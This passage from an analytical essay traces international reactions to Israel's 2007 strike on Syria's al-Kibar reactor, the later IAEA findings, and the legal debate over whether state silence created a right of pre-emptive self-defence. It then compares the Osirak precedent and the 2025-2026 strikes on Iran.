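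The briefing also included the first official American comment on whether Israel had been right to bomb. "We understand the Israeli action," an official said, calling the reactor a threat to regional peace and security. He denied that Washington had given permission and offered no legal argument for or against the strike.

Assad dismissed the American claims in a Qatari newspaper. According to the Associated Press (2008), he said the site was an unfinished military position and asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. But air defences would have drawn attention to a building Syria was trying to hide. North Korea made no public response, which Crail connects with a tentative agreement that it would not deny the American account.

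### ElBaradei's criticism and the Security Council's inaction

The IAEA received the American evidence on the day of the briefing, more than seven months after the strike. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, ElBaradei (2008) deplored the failure to give the agency the information in time to check it. He also said that Israel's unilateral use of force undermined "the due process of verification" on which the non-proliferation system depends. In June he again called it "deeply regrettable" that force had been used before the facts were established, according to World Nuclear News' *ElBaradei reports on IAEA's activities in 2007*.

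On 25 April a spokesperson for Secretary-General Ban read reporters a summary of the IAEA's statement that left out the criticism of Israel and of the delay. When asked about Syria, she referred reporters to the IAEA. The Security Council had dealt with non-proliferation that morning, but the business she reported was a three-year extension for a committee that oversees national controls on weapons of mass destruction. Her remarks are in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2008).

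The Council could have met to discuss either the strike or the reactor. Joyner (2008), in *North Korean Links to Building of a Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, a legal analysis published four days after the briefing, judged that Israel's attack was almost certainly a breach of international law and that, if the American allegations were true, Syria had breached its safeguards agreement by not declaring the reactor. In October 2006 the Council had also ordered all states to stop procuring nuclear equipment from North Korea, so Syria would have violated a binding resolution if it acquired any after that date. Governments that did not want to discuss Israel could have asked for a meeting about North Korea's exports. But the Council debated neither the strike nor the reactor that spring.

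In July the proliferation expert Leonard Spector told a panel at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that the muted reaction was "quite striking". He guessed that observers were "recalibrating" their response to such attacks in light of Bush's doctrine of pre-emptive war. A cautious government could also still say it was waiting for the inspectors.

### The inspectors' evidence

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit al-Kibar on 23 June 2008. By then it had buried the ruins and put up a new building on top. The inspectors took environmental samples, but Syria did not give them the documents they requested or access to the debris and equipment from the destroyed building, as the IAEA (2010) recorded.

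The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) reported a significant number of particles of man-made natural uranium in the samples. This uranium had not been enriched, but it came from chemical processing, not from the local soil. Syria had never declared uranium of this type. The particles fitted the American account, since a reactor like the one at Yongbyon runs on natural uranium, but they did not show how much uranium had been at the site or what form it took.

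Syria replied that the uranium came from the missiles Israel had dropped. Some armour-piercing ammunition contains depleted uranium, but this is a by-product of enrichment and has a different composition. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that no country is known to have used natural uranium in a bomb or missile. Syria had also acquired large quantities of graphite, which it said was for civilian use. The agency answered that the graphite could equally have been used in a reactor.

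American diplomats thought the IAEA's first written report, in November 2008, already justified a resolution. The subject line of *IAEA/Syria* (2008), a leaked cable from the US mission to the UN in Vienna, said the report contained "multiple smoking guns". But the agency spent over two more years asking for access. According to UN News' *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011), Syria had not cooperated over the building since the June 2008 visit.

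ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, finally reached a conclusion without Syria's help. In a report of 24 May 2011 and a speech to the Board of Governors in June, he said the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. He called this the agency's best assessment of all the information it had. Doubt remained partly because Syria had removed the wreckage that could have settled the matter.

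### The vote against Syria

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. The Council's members discussed the report in private in July. They adopted no resolution and imposed no sanctions on Syria, and the Council did not penalize Israel either.

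The Board's resolution, IAEA (2011), noted "with serious concern" that Syria had refused to discuss the nature of the site. The paragraph on the reactor refers to "the building destroyed at the Dair Alzour site in September 2007" without naming the country that destroyed it. In June 1981 the same Board had condemned Israel five days after the Osirak raid.

The agency's role may partly explain the difference. Its job is to check declarations, and Syria had broken its duty to declare, while Israel had broken no safeguards obligation to the agency. But the agency had the same job in 1981, when the Board condemned Israel. The Board was then defending Iraq, a member that had admitted inspectors, whereas Syria had kept them out. Syria's international position was also much worse by 2011, because Assad's forces had been shooting at protesters since March.

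The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, eventually condemned the strike at its August 2012 summit in Tehran. In its final document, it called the "Israeli attack against a Syrian facility" a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. A legal scholar quotes the passage in a comment below the Opinio Juris post *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence*.

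This declaration is the closest the al-Kibar strike has come to being formally condemned, and accounts that describe the world as silent tend to omit it. Its weight is limited because the movement is a political grouping with no authority over Israel, it waited almost five years, and its host was Syria's closest ally. The same paragraph also welcomed Syria's "cooperation with the IAEA", fourteen months after the agency's Board had found hardly any. The declaration shows that many governments were willing to call the strike unlawful when doing so had no consequences for them, but none of them had taken the matter to the Security Council.

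### Israel's acknowledgement in 2018

Israel officially admitted the strike in March 2018, when its military censor lifted the order that had made Israeli journalists attribute the story to foreign sources. Former ministers and pilots then gave interviews about the discovery of the reactor, the quarrels in the cabinet and the flight. Foreign journalists had already published most of these details. Chachko points out that Israel was now officially taking responsibility for the first time, but that it gave no legal justification for the strike.

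Chachko found that the admission led to no further international condemnation. Other governments had little reason to reopen the matter. Syria was in its eighth year of civil war, and after Assad's attacks on civilians, few governments besides Russia wanted to defend his sovereignty. Islamic State had also controlled the area around al-Kibar for part of the war, and might have captured the reactor if Israel had not destroyed it. That possibility made the strike look wiser in 2018, much as the Gulf War had changed opinions of the Osirak raid. Nobody could have known this in 2007, so it does not help to explain why governments kept quiet then. Lawyers disagreed about whether an admission without a legal claim required other states to respond.

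### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government agreed to help the IAEA with its inquiry. According to *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025), Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, met Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus in June 2025 and secured unrestricted access to four locations.

That September the IAEA reported on samples it had taken in 2024 at three places connected with al-Kibar. It found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* explains that some of the particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step towards making fuel. Syria's new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles.

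The larger discovery came in 2026, when the Syrian government wrote to the agency on 17 July about an undeclared site. Grossi visited it with inspectors in August and told reporters that they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had spent two years watching a place called "Site 99", where, according to two Israeli officials, Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the al-Kibar project.

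Inspectors counted about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and concluded that Syria had made the reactor's fuel on its own territory. These figures come from a confidential IAEA report seen by Murphy (2026) and described in the Reuters dispatch *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The rods alone would roughly fill a reactor the size of Yongbyon's. This discovery largely resolves the question that American officials declined to answer in 2008. If Syria had finished the rods before September 2007, the claim that it was close to starting the reactor was stronger than it looked at the time.

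The evidence on reprocessing is thinner. The same IAEA report linked one of the three connected sites to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). A plan to separate plutonium supports the American belief that the reactor was for weapons, but it does not show that a working plant existed, and inspectors have not reported finding a warhead design. Grossi said that the reactor had been "almost completed" and that its type was very efficient at making material for weapons, but that intentions "cannot be judged".

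At al-Kibar, Syrian workers had begun to dig out the ruins. Inspectors who returned on 29 August saw cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Zappei and Colborne (2026) report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Grossi thought it very possible that Assad's government had set off explosions there to obstruct an investigation. Grossi had no instructions to look further into North Korea's role. The Institute for Science and International Security, which had published the first satellite images of the site in 2007, said that the full scope of the project and of North Korea's help was still unknown.

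Israel destroyed the reactor in a few minutes, but the findings show that tonnes of its fuel stayed hidden in Syria for almost nineteen years, through a civil war, without any inspector knowing where it was. The agency gained control of the uranium only after a change of government in Damascus. Bush's plan to demand inspections in 2007 might have exposed the fuel sooner, or Assad might have hidden it just as well.

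On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed the resolution (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Speaking for Britain, Farrey congratulated the new Syrian government and blamed the old one for the undeclared reactor, but did not mention that Israel had bombed it (Farrey 2026, *Syria*).

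In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's delegation condemned Israel's attacks on Syria and called for the aggressor to be held accountable. The delegation said that one of Grossi's deputies had acknowledged, at a briefing a week earlier, that past attacks had impeded the agency's access to sites in Syria. Iran had an interest in making this point because Israel and the United States had bombed its own nuclear sites in June 2025. The point is still a fair objection to bombing a suspected reactor before inspectors have seen it, although Assad's government did far more than Israel to keep inspectors from the evidence at al-Kibar.

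## Whether the silence about al-Kibar changed the law

### The case for a new right

States condemned a preventive strike on a reactor in 1981 but did not condemn a similar strike in 2007, and some lawyers think this shows that the law on force is changing. Silence about a practice can amount to accepting it as lawful. On this view, states are coming to accept a right to destroy another country's nuclear weapons programme before it produces a weapon.

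Daniel Joyner made a version of this argument in May 2013, in Arms Control Law's *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense*, just after Israel bombed sites in Syria that it said held Iranian missiles bound for Hezbollah. In 2008 he had judged the al-Kibar raid almost certainly unlawful, and he thought the new strikes were unlawful too, because no existing rule lets a state attack stored missiles that someone might later fire at it. But he thought a series of such strikes could change the law. Few countries can carry them out, just as few can launch satellites, so a handful of cases might be enough to create custom. The states that carried out the strikes would have to claim a right to do so, and other states would have to acquiesce.

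Joyner concluded that the law had probably not changed yet but that a right to strike weapons programmes was "likely emerging". He thought states had probably acquiesced in the al-Kibar raid, and he expected them to do the same over the 2013 strikes. He called this an impression, not the result of a systematic study, and said he was describing the trend without endorsing it.

Chachko was more cautious in 2018. She thought it would be "unwise" to conclude that the states that did not protest had accepted a right of pre-emptive self-defence. But she set out a self-defence argument that Israel could have made more plausibly in 2007 than in 1981, because Syria was a hostile neighbour building a military reactor in secret, whereas Osirak was a distant, declared reactor that France had helped to build. The muted response "could suggest" that some governments would entertain a right to strike in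 such extreme circumstances, though a right that narrow would not have covered Osirak. Deeks gives the general idea some support, finding that the rules on when a state may act in self-defence are still evolving, particularly for weapons of mass destruction.

The debate is about what states did in 2007 and afterwards, and what their conduct meant. Nobody in it disputes that states rejected Israel's legal claim in 1981.

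### The governments that objected

Other governments were less silent than proponents of the argument assume. Syria, whose rights the strike affected most directly, wrote to the Security Council within three days to say that Israel had defied the UN Charter. The Non-Aligned Movement also condemned the strike, earlier than lawyers usually say.

Andrew Garwood-Gowers, an Australian law professor, published a study in 2011 on whether the al-Kibar strike was a test case for pre-emptive self-defence. Lederman, a former US Justice Department lawyer, wrote in the blog post *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the study stressed the virtual silence of other states. In a later comment on Opinio Juris, Garwood-Gowers pointed to the Non-Aligned Movement's condemnation of the strike at its 2012 Tehran summit. But the Tehran text repeated a paragraph that the movement's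 leaders had adopted at Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, on 16 July 2009, less than two years after the raid.

The movement also sent this text to the Security Council. Before a Council meeting of world leaders on disarmament, Egypt's ambassador forwarded the summit's paragraphs on nuclear weapons (Abdelaziz, 2009, *Identical letters dated 11 September 2009 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt*). He asked the Council to take them into account in anything it adopted, but did not ask for a debate on the strike. The condemnation is one sentence in several pages about other matters, so a delegation could easily have missed it.

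Israel reportedly asked Egypt to stay silent in 2007, but Egypt hosted the 2009 summit and circulated its condemnation of the strike at the UN. Egypt's earlier silence is therefore poor evidence that it thought the strike lawful. The 2009 text is also harder to dismiss than the 2012 one, which could be read as a favour to Syria from Iran, the host that year.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that restates and develops international law, addresses how much weight such a text deserves in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). In its view, a conference resolution cannot create a customary rule, but it can be evidence of what states believe the law to be. The evidence is stronger if the text refers to the law and has broad support. The leaders at Sharm el-Sheikh based their objection on the Charter's ban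 on force and represented more than half of the UN's members.

The Non-Aligned Movement (2012) also declared in Tehran that any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, finished or under construction, is a grave violation of international law. That declaration might not cover a secret reactor built for weapons, but the movement condemned the al-Kibar strike under the general ban on force, which has no exception for secret reactors.

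Joyner would give these declarations less weight. When a reader of his 2013 post pointed out that the movement's coordinating bureau had condemned that month's strikes within two days, Joyner agreed that this counted as evidence, but thought such statements reflected views on Israel's existence more than an appraisal of the incident. He may be right about some members. But many governments disliked Assad, so their silence may also have been political, and the argument for a new right cannot discount the protests on that ground while taking the silence at face value.

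### When silence counts as acceptance

Many governments outside the movement, including most Western ones, never said publicly whether the strike was lawful. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a state's failure to react over time may be evidence that it accepts a practice as law, if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction. These conditions are meant to exclude silence unrelated to the law. The conclusions do not bind states, but the UN General Assembly welcomed them.

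A state is in a position to react if it knows about the practice, or must know because of the publicity, and has enough time and the ability to respond. Few governments met these conditions in September 2007, but most did after the American briefing of April 2008.

It is harder to say whose reaction the circumstances called for. The Commission gives the example of a practice that harms the interests or rights of the silent state. The al-Kibar strike harmed Syria and Turkey in this way, and both complained. Other countries had lost nothing, although every UN member has a legal interest in the ban on the use of force.

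In *State silence in international law*, a lecture to European governments' legal advisers, Azaria (2026) argues that this shared interest does not oblige every state to object whenever another state claims a wider right to use force. If it did, she reasons, each unanswered claim would weaken a ban that exists to protect everyone. She expects more of states in the region and of Security Council members, who have a political duty to assess any justification for force. On that view, the Council's fifteen members in 2007 had more reason to speak than most states. Their silence is the best evidence for acquiescence, but Syria had sent them only a letter saying that the bombs had hit nothing, and Israel had given them no justification to assess.

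Government lawyers also disagree about whether a state that is not a party to the conflict is expected to respond. In Azaria's ongoing anonymous questionnaire, some say yes, some say no, and some do not know. She also suggested eleven non-legal reasons for staying silent, and those who answered had experienced all of them. Nobody from Asia or the Pacific had replied, so the sample is incomplete. Still, if officials disagree about whether silence commits them to anything, it is risky to infer a legal belief from their silence.

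Azaria notes, however, that international courts have rarely accepted political or economic reasons as an excuse for silence. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, Thailand lost a temple to Cambodia partly because it had not objected to a map that placed the temple on the Cambodian side. Governments therefore cannot assume that a good political reason will cancel the legal effect of saying nothing. But most of these cases were territorial disputes between two states, in which the silent state could see exactly what the other was claiming.

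In a 2008 judgment on another territorial dispute, the International Court of Justice held that silence "may also speak", but only if the other state's conduct calls for a response. Azaria, in *Not All State Silences 'Speak'*, objects to the metaphor because she sees acquiescence as a presumption that others draw from silence, not something the silent state communicates. Contrary evidence can therefore rebut the presumption, and there is written evidence of this kind for the members of the Non-Aligned Movement.

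Research on the use of force in general also gives reason for caution. *Quantum of Silence*, a Harvard study by Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019), concludes that no amount of silence has clear legal force in this field. Silence is the normal response, since no government could comment on everything that others do. The study catalogues more than 400 letters, sent between 1945 and 2018, in which states told the Security Council that they were acting in self-defence. The UN does not routinely alert its other members to these letters, so some governments may have said nothing because they never saw the claim.

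*Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) lists cases in which scholars have treated silence as legally significant, from Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda to the air campaign against Islamic State in Syria that began in 2014. Scholars who rely on silence usually do so to argue for wider rights to use force. Their arguments may still be right, but courts and government lawyers read this scholarship, so a doubtful inference about what governments believe can influence the law.

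### A strike without a legal claim

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, answered Chachko in the Opinio Juris post with the more basic objection that Israel had claimed no right for other states to accept. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice said that reliance on a "novel right" might help change customary law if other states shared it in principle. But the court refused to attribute legal views to governments that had not put them forward themselves. The United States had given political reasons for some of its interventions, and the court would not treat those as claims about the law.

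Heller applied this reasoning to al-Kibar. Israel did not even admit the strike in 2007, so no state had to respond to a legal argument about it, and the Non-Aligned countries' silence had no legal consequence. Heller found it hard to believe that they would have ignored an open claim of pre-emptive self-defence, a doctrine the movement had rejected as recently as 2005.

Chachko replied that the International Law Commission does not require an attacker to have stated a legal position before other states have a duty to react. In her view, the bombing itself might have called for a response, and so might Israel's later admission. She also thought Heller was speculating about the Non-Aligned countries' motives as much as anyone who read their silence as support. Heller answered that Israel might have known the strike was unlawful and gone ahead anyway, and that other states should not have to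 guess.

The 2009 declaration confirms Heller's guess that the movement considered the strike illegal, but it also shows that governments could object without waiting for Israel to explain itself. Chachko is right that a bombing can warrant protest whatever the attacker says about it. But Heller has the better answer on what silence could establish, because a state can accept a rule only if somebody has proposed it.

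Azaria makes the same point about conflicting claims when she asks what the silent states would be agreeing to. A government that kept quiet about al-Kibar might have accepted a right to destroy secret reactors. It might have thought that Israel and Syria were still at war, a justification unrelated to reactors. Or it might have considered the strike illegal and decided to overlook it. Lawyers had to guess in the same way after Israel reportedly attacked an arms depot near Damascus in January 2018 and again offered no legal defence. Just Security's *Recent Israeli Strikes on Syria and the Prohibition on the Unilateral Use of Force* rejects two justifications that other writers had offered for such strikes: an unfinished war dating from 1967, and anticipatory self-defence against Hezbollah. It points out that if the war had never ended, Syria could lawfully bomb Israel too.

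The best reply to Heller is that Israel had already stated its claim in the Begin doctrine of 1981, which Chachko thinks Israel applied again at al-Kibar. But the Security Council answered that claim in Resolution 487, which called on Israel to refrain from any such acts in future, and the Non-Aligned leaders were still citing the resolution in 2009. Azaria also expects a claim to be clear and consistently held, and Israel did not repeat this one for al-Kibar, either in 2007 or when it admitted the strike.

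Lederman had asked whether a covert operation can help to create custom once leaks have made the facts generally known. In a comment on the post, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic answered that it cannot, because custom develops in public, with some states stating a rule and others responding. He thought the al-Kibar strike had "nil" legal implications for the time being, although later events might lead states to reinterpret it. In another comment, Heller quoted Ruys, who rejects the strike as a precedent because the facts were uncertain, Israel gave no justification and other states barely reacted. Ruys also records that some members of the US Congress introduced a resolution supporting Israel's right of self-defence, but the House of Representatives never voted on it.

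### Why Israel offered no justification

Some lawyers think Israel's silence is evidence against a right to strike. Craig Martin, another commenter on Lederman's post, suggested that states usually act covertly because they know their actions are unlawful. If so, even widespread covert practice would show the opposite of *opinio juris*. Christine Gray, a British authority on the law on the use of force, wrote that Israel's silence "may be taken as an indication" that it did not find pre-emption a plausible legal justification.

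Chachko replies that Israel kept quiet to avoid a war, and the accounts of Olmert's planning support her. A government can want secrecy for military reasons and still be confident of its legal position, so Gray's inference is unreliable. But Chachko's explanation does not make the strike a precedent. She accepts that Israel's legal position is unknown, and Israel gave other governments no legal claim to respond to.

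When Israel admitted the 2007 raid in March 2018, the danger of retaliation had largely passed, yet it still gave no legal justification. Chachko urged it to publish its position, "if such a position exists". Heller remarked that Israel does not usually hesitate to defend its actions in legal terms that other states reject. The continued silence makes Gray's reading somewhat more plausible than it was in 2007. Israel may also have seen no reason to start a legal argument over a strike that hardly anyone was contesting.

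The admission settled who had bombed the reactor, so governments could no longer claim to be unsure. Heller thought it had no legal effect, because admitting an act is different from claiming a right to commit it. Chachko thought it might have called for a reaction. That seems a lot to ask of governments more than ten years after the strike, especially those that had already declared it illegal.

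Silence would have counted for more if Israel had claimed a right to destroy hostile reactors when it admitted the strike, but it probably still would not have changed the law. The ban on force is a peremptory rule (*jus cogens*), so states cannot set it aside by agreement. It can change only if the international community as a whole accepts the change. Azaria thinks this would take clear and consistent claims from a broad group of states, made where all states could be expected to respond, such as in a General Assembly debate.

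Joyner's comparison with satellites is weak because the first satellites did not break a rule that states already regarded as fundamental. His series of cases is also short. States condemned the strike on Osirak, Israel made no legal claim for the strike on al-Kibar, and the 2013 strikes hit missiles in transit, not a nuclear programme.

### Toleration and permission

Governments can leave a strike unpunished without creating a right that other states may invoke. They can tolerate one attack and treat the next attacker differently, whereas a legal right would belong to every state in the same position. A reader of the Arms Control Law post told Joyner that if Israel may bomb other countries to stop the spread of weapons, so may Iran, China and Russia. Joyner called this a fair point and wondered whether such a right would leave any effective law on the use of force.

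If Israel had been exercising a right of self-defence, Syria could not lawfully have fought off the Israeli aircraft, because no state may use force in self-defence against lawful self-defence. Israel would also have owed nothing for the damage. None of the governments that stayed silent in 2007 said that it accepted those consequences.

People can approve of a strike and still think it illegal. Joyner considered the 2013 strikes unlawful, but wrote that he would probably have ordered them if he had been an Israeli defence official. Some governments may have felt the same about al-Kibar. The American official who expressed understanding for Israel's action in April 2008 did not call it lawful. In 2026, commentators openly debated whether strikes on Iran were "illegal but legitimate".

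Toleration can still weaken the ban on force. Just Security argues that unlawful strikes damage the rule even when the attacker's silence keeps them from becoming precedents. Azaria warns that a rule may eventually lapse if states break it repeatedly and nobody objects, though she sees no sign that the ban on force is close to lapsing. She thinks a more immediate risk is that a government will take advantage of earlier silence to claim a new right openly. Other states would then face a legal claim, as they did in 1981, and their silence would be harder to explain away.

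## Reactions to the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Both governments openly claimed the strikes and defended them as lawful, so other states had a legal argument to answer, as they had after the Osirak strike in 1981 but not after the al-Kibar strike in 2007. Many governments objected, but the Security Council did not condemn the strikes. In February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much larger war against Iran. Iran responded by attacking its neighbours, and the Council condemned it for those attacks.

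### The targets in June 2025

Iran has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump abandoned that deal in his first term, and Iran expanded the programme. By 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, a plant deep underground. American intelligence agencies thought Iran could turn its stock into bomb-grade uranium within days. They also thought it was at least a year away from a missile warhead and had not decided to build one.

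Iran and the United States began talks in April 2025, with Oman as mediator, but had reached no agreement by June. On 12 June the IAEA found Iran in non-compliance, citing "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared sites. Iraq had faced no such finding in 1981, and the agency's Board did not find Syria in non-compliance until almost four years after the al-Kibar strike. The finding against Iran supported Israel's suspicions but did not authorize any state to use force.

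Israel attacked the next day. According to L'Orient Today, a Lebanese news outlet, the first strikes hit more than 100 sites, including nuclear facilities, missile factories and command posts, and targeted leading figures in the nuclear programme. Over the following days Israel killed military commanders and scientists and bombed a prison that held political prisoners. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. By 21 June, Iran's health ministry had counted 430 dead, and Israel had reported 25.

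Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, at first called Israel's action "unilateral" and said the United States was not involved. But Israel wanted American help, because only the United States had bombs that could reach the deepest plants. On 22 June American stealth bombers dropped these "bunker busters" on Fordow and on Natanz, another enrichment plant, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The American strike resembled the Osirak raid more than Israel's campaign did, because it hit only nuclear sites.

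Trump announced that the enrichment plants had been "completely and totally obliterated". Other assessments suggested that Iran could recover within months. Iran warned Qatar and then retaliated on 23 June by firing missiles at an American base there. A ceasefire took effect the next day.

### The letters claiming self-defence

Israel (2025) reported its operation to the Security Council in a letter dated 17 June from its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. He described it as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and wrote that Israel had acted to thwart "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks" and had used "the last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, reports that he also accused Iran of planning to make 10,000 ballistic missiles in three years and of surrounding Israel with armed groups in a "ring of fire".

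Blum dismissed the Caroline test as absurd in 1981, but in 2025 Israel wrote as though it met that test, describing its attack as a last resort against an imminent threat. Its case was therefore less novel than Blum's, and a government could accept it without agreeing to a new rule for the nuclear age.

Sa'ar's argument combined the danger of an imminent attack with that of missing the last window to prevent Iran from "acquiring" a nuclear weapon. These are different dangers, because the window would close before Iran had a nuclear weapon to use. Wilmshurst's test of whether delay would leave a state unable to defend itself gives the "last window" argument some support. But American intelligence assessed that Iran was at least a year from a warhead and had not chosen to build one, which makes it hard to call a nuclear attack imminent. Iran's conventional missiles were a more immediate threat,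 though they alone do not explain an attack on enrichment plants.

The United States sent its own letter five days after its strike. In *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the United States Mission to the United Nations claimed collective self-defence, the right to help another state that is lawfully defending itself. The American case therefore depended largely on Israel's. The Mission also described Israel's June campaign as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict between Israel and Iran, in which case it would matter less whether an Iranian attack was imminent.

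According to the letter, "peaceful measures were exhausted". Kirkpatrick had faulted Israel in 1981 for not exhausting them, and in 2025 the claim was open to dispute. Iran's ambassador told the Security Council that his government had been preparing for another round of talks with the United States on 15 June when Israel attacked on 13 June. The Americans answered that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith and would not stop enriching uranium beyond civilian needs.

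### The Security Council on 22 June 2025

The UN Security Council met at Iran's request on the day of the American strike. The United Nations' summary of the meeting, *United States Bombing of Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Marks ‘Perilous Turn’*, quotes Secretary-General António Guterres in its title. He called for a return to serious negotiations with full access for inspectors.

Grossi, speaking for the IAEA, said that armed attacks on nuclear facilities "should never take place" because they could release radioactive material across borders. Iran had reported no rise in radiation outside the three sites. Grossi said there were craters at Fordow but nobody could yet assess the underground damage. At Isfahan, the strikes appeared to have hit the entrances to tunnels where Iran stored enriched material. The bombing had made it harder for inspectors to find out what Iran had, as the strike on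 al-Kibar had done in Syria.

Russia accused the United States of "wholesale disregard" for international law and recalled the American presentation of 2003 on Iraq's supposed weapons. China and Russia urged members to support a draft resolution condemning the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Pakistan said that bombing facilities under IAEA safeguards clearly broke international law, and Algeria said the same of attacks on any peaceful nuclear site. Sierra Leone's delegate objected that the Council had not authorised the strikes and that nobody had clearly invoked self-defence against an imminent attack. Sierra Leone had made a similar argument against Israel in 1981.

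European members were far more guarded. Britain's representative said that her country had taken no part in the strikes and that the priority was to calm the conflict. She also described the American bombing as action "to alleviate" the threat from Iran's nuclear programme. In 1981 Britain had told the same body that Israel's raid failed the Caroline test. France asked Iran not to retaliate, Denmark urged it to negotiate, and Greece wanted inspectors to check Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Slovenia was worried by the "unclear nature" of the Iranian programme. In the summary, none of these governments calls the strikes unlawful. All but Slovenia had belonged to the European Community in 1981, when it refused to extend Article 51 to attacks on alleged weapons programmes.

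Arab governments varied in tone. Kuwait, speaking for the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, called for an immediate end to military action and blamed nobody. Iraq, whose reactor Israel had destroyed, said that attacking nuclear facilities set a dangerous precedent and condemned the violation of its airspace. Somalia, an Arab League member, repeated its call for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Qatar was much blunter the following day, when it called Iran's missile attack on the base on its territory a "blatant violation" of its sovereignty.

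Other developing countries were also divided. Guyana, which held the Council's presidency, warned against a cycle of retaliation, and Panama said the search for a purely military solution was one of the things inflaming the conflict. Neither went as far as Pakistan or Sierra Leone. Only Israel clearly supported the American strike, and its ambassador thanked the United States for removing "the greatest existential threat" to the free world.

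The Council did not adopt the draft condemnation. The United States could have vetoed it, which is enough to explain the outcome, but the draft may also have lacked the nine votes a resolution needs. Only five of the fifteen members (Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone) plainly challenged the legality of the strike in the debate. Some of the others might have voted for a condemnation if it had reached a vote, but their speeches did not commit them to one.

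Iran also appealed to the precedent of Osirak. The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reports that Iran cited Resolution 487 in a letter to Guterres and asked the UN to reject the Israeli and American claims of self-defence. The resolution strongly supported Iran's case, but Iran's record with the inspectors weakened it. Iraq had been in good standing with the IAEA in 1981, while the agency had just found Iran in breach of its obligations.

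### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating over the nuclear programme. Trump announced "major combat operations" in a video. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders.

The 2026 war is less comparable to the Osirak and al-Kibar strikes. Israel had tried to keep the al-Kibar strike small enough for Syria's president to ignore. In 2026 the attackers killed a head of state, and their aims included destroying Iran's missiles, ending its support for armed groups abroad and creating the conditions for a new government. Iran's rulers had also killed many thousands of protesters that January. A government might have welcomed the attack for any of these reasons, so its support is weak evidence of its view of bombing nuclear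 sites.

Iran fired back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states, where it also struck energy installations and data centres. *Active, Articulated Silence*, Sedehi's legal analysis of Europe's response, says the active phase of the war lasted 39 days and ended with a ceasefire in April. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports. In June, Trump signed a deal at Versailles that allowed 60 days to end the war and settle the nuclear dispute, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the deadline expired in August without a settlement.

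After the midterm elections, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump had told CNN in November that renewed American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks. The fighting at sea still continued. *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) described reports on 3 December that American forces in the Strait of Hormuz might have suffered more damage than their government had disclosed.

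The next day, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* also cites an interview in which Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. By then the blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels.

ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes in early December, though less intensely than in the first weeks. On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that "it was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table" and that Iran was willing to negotiate but did not trust Washington.

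### Resolution 2817 and the Russian draft

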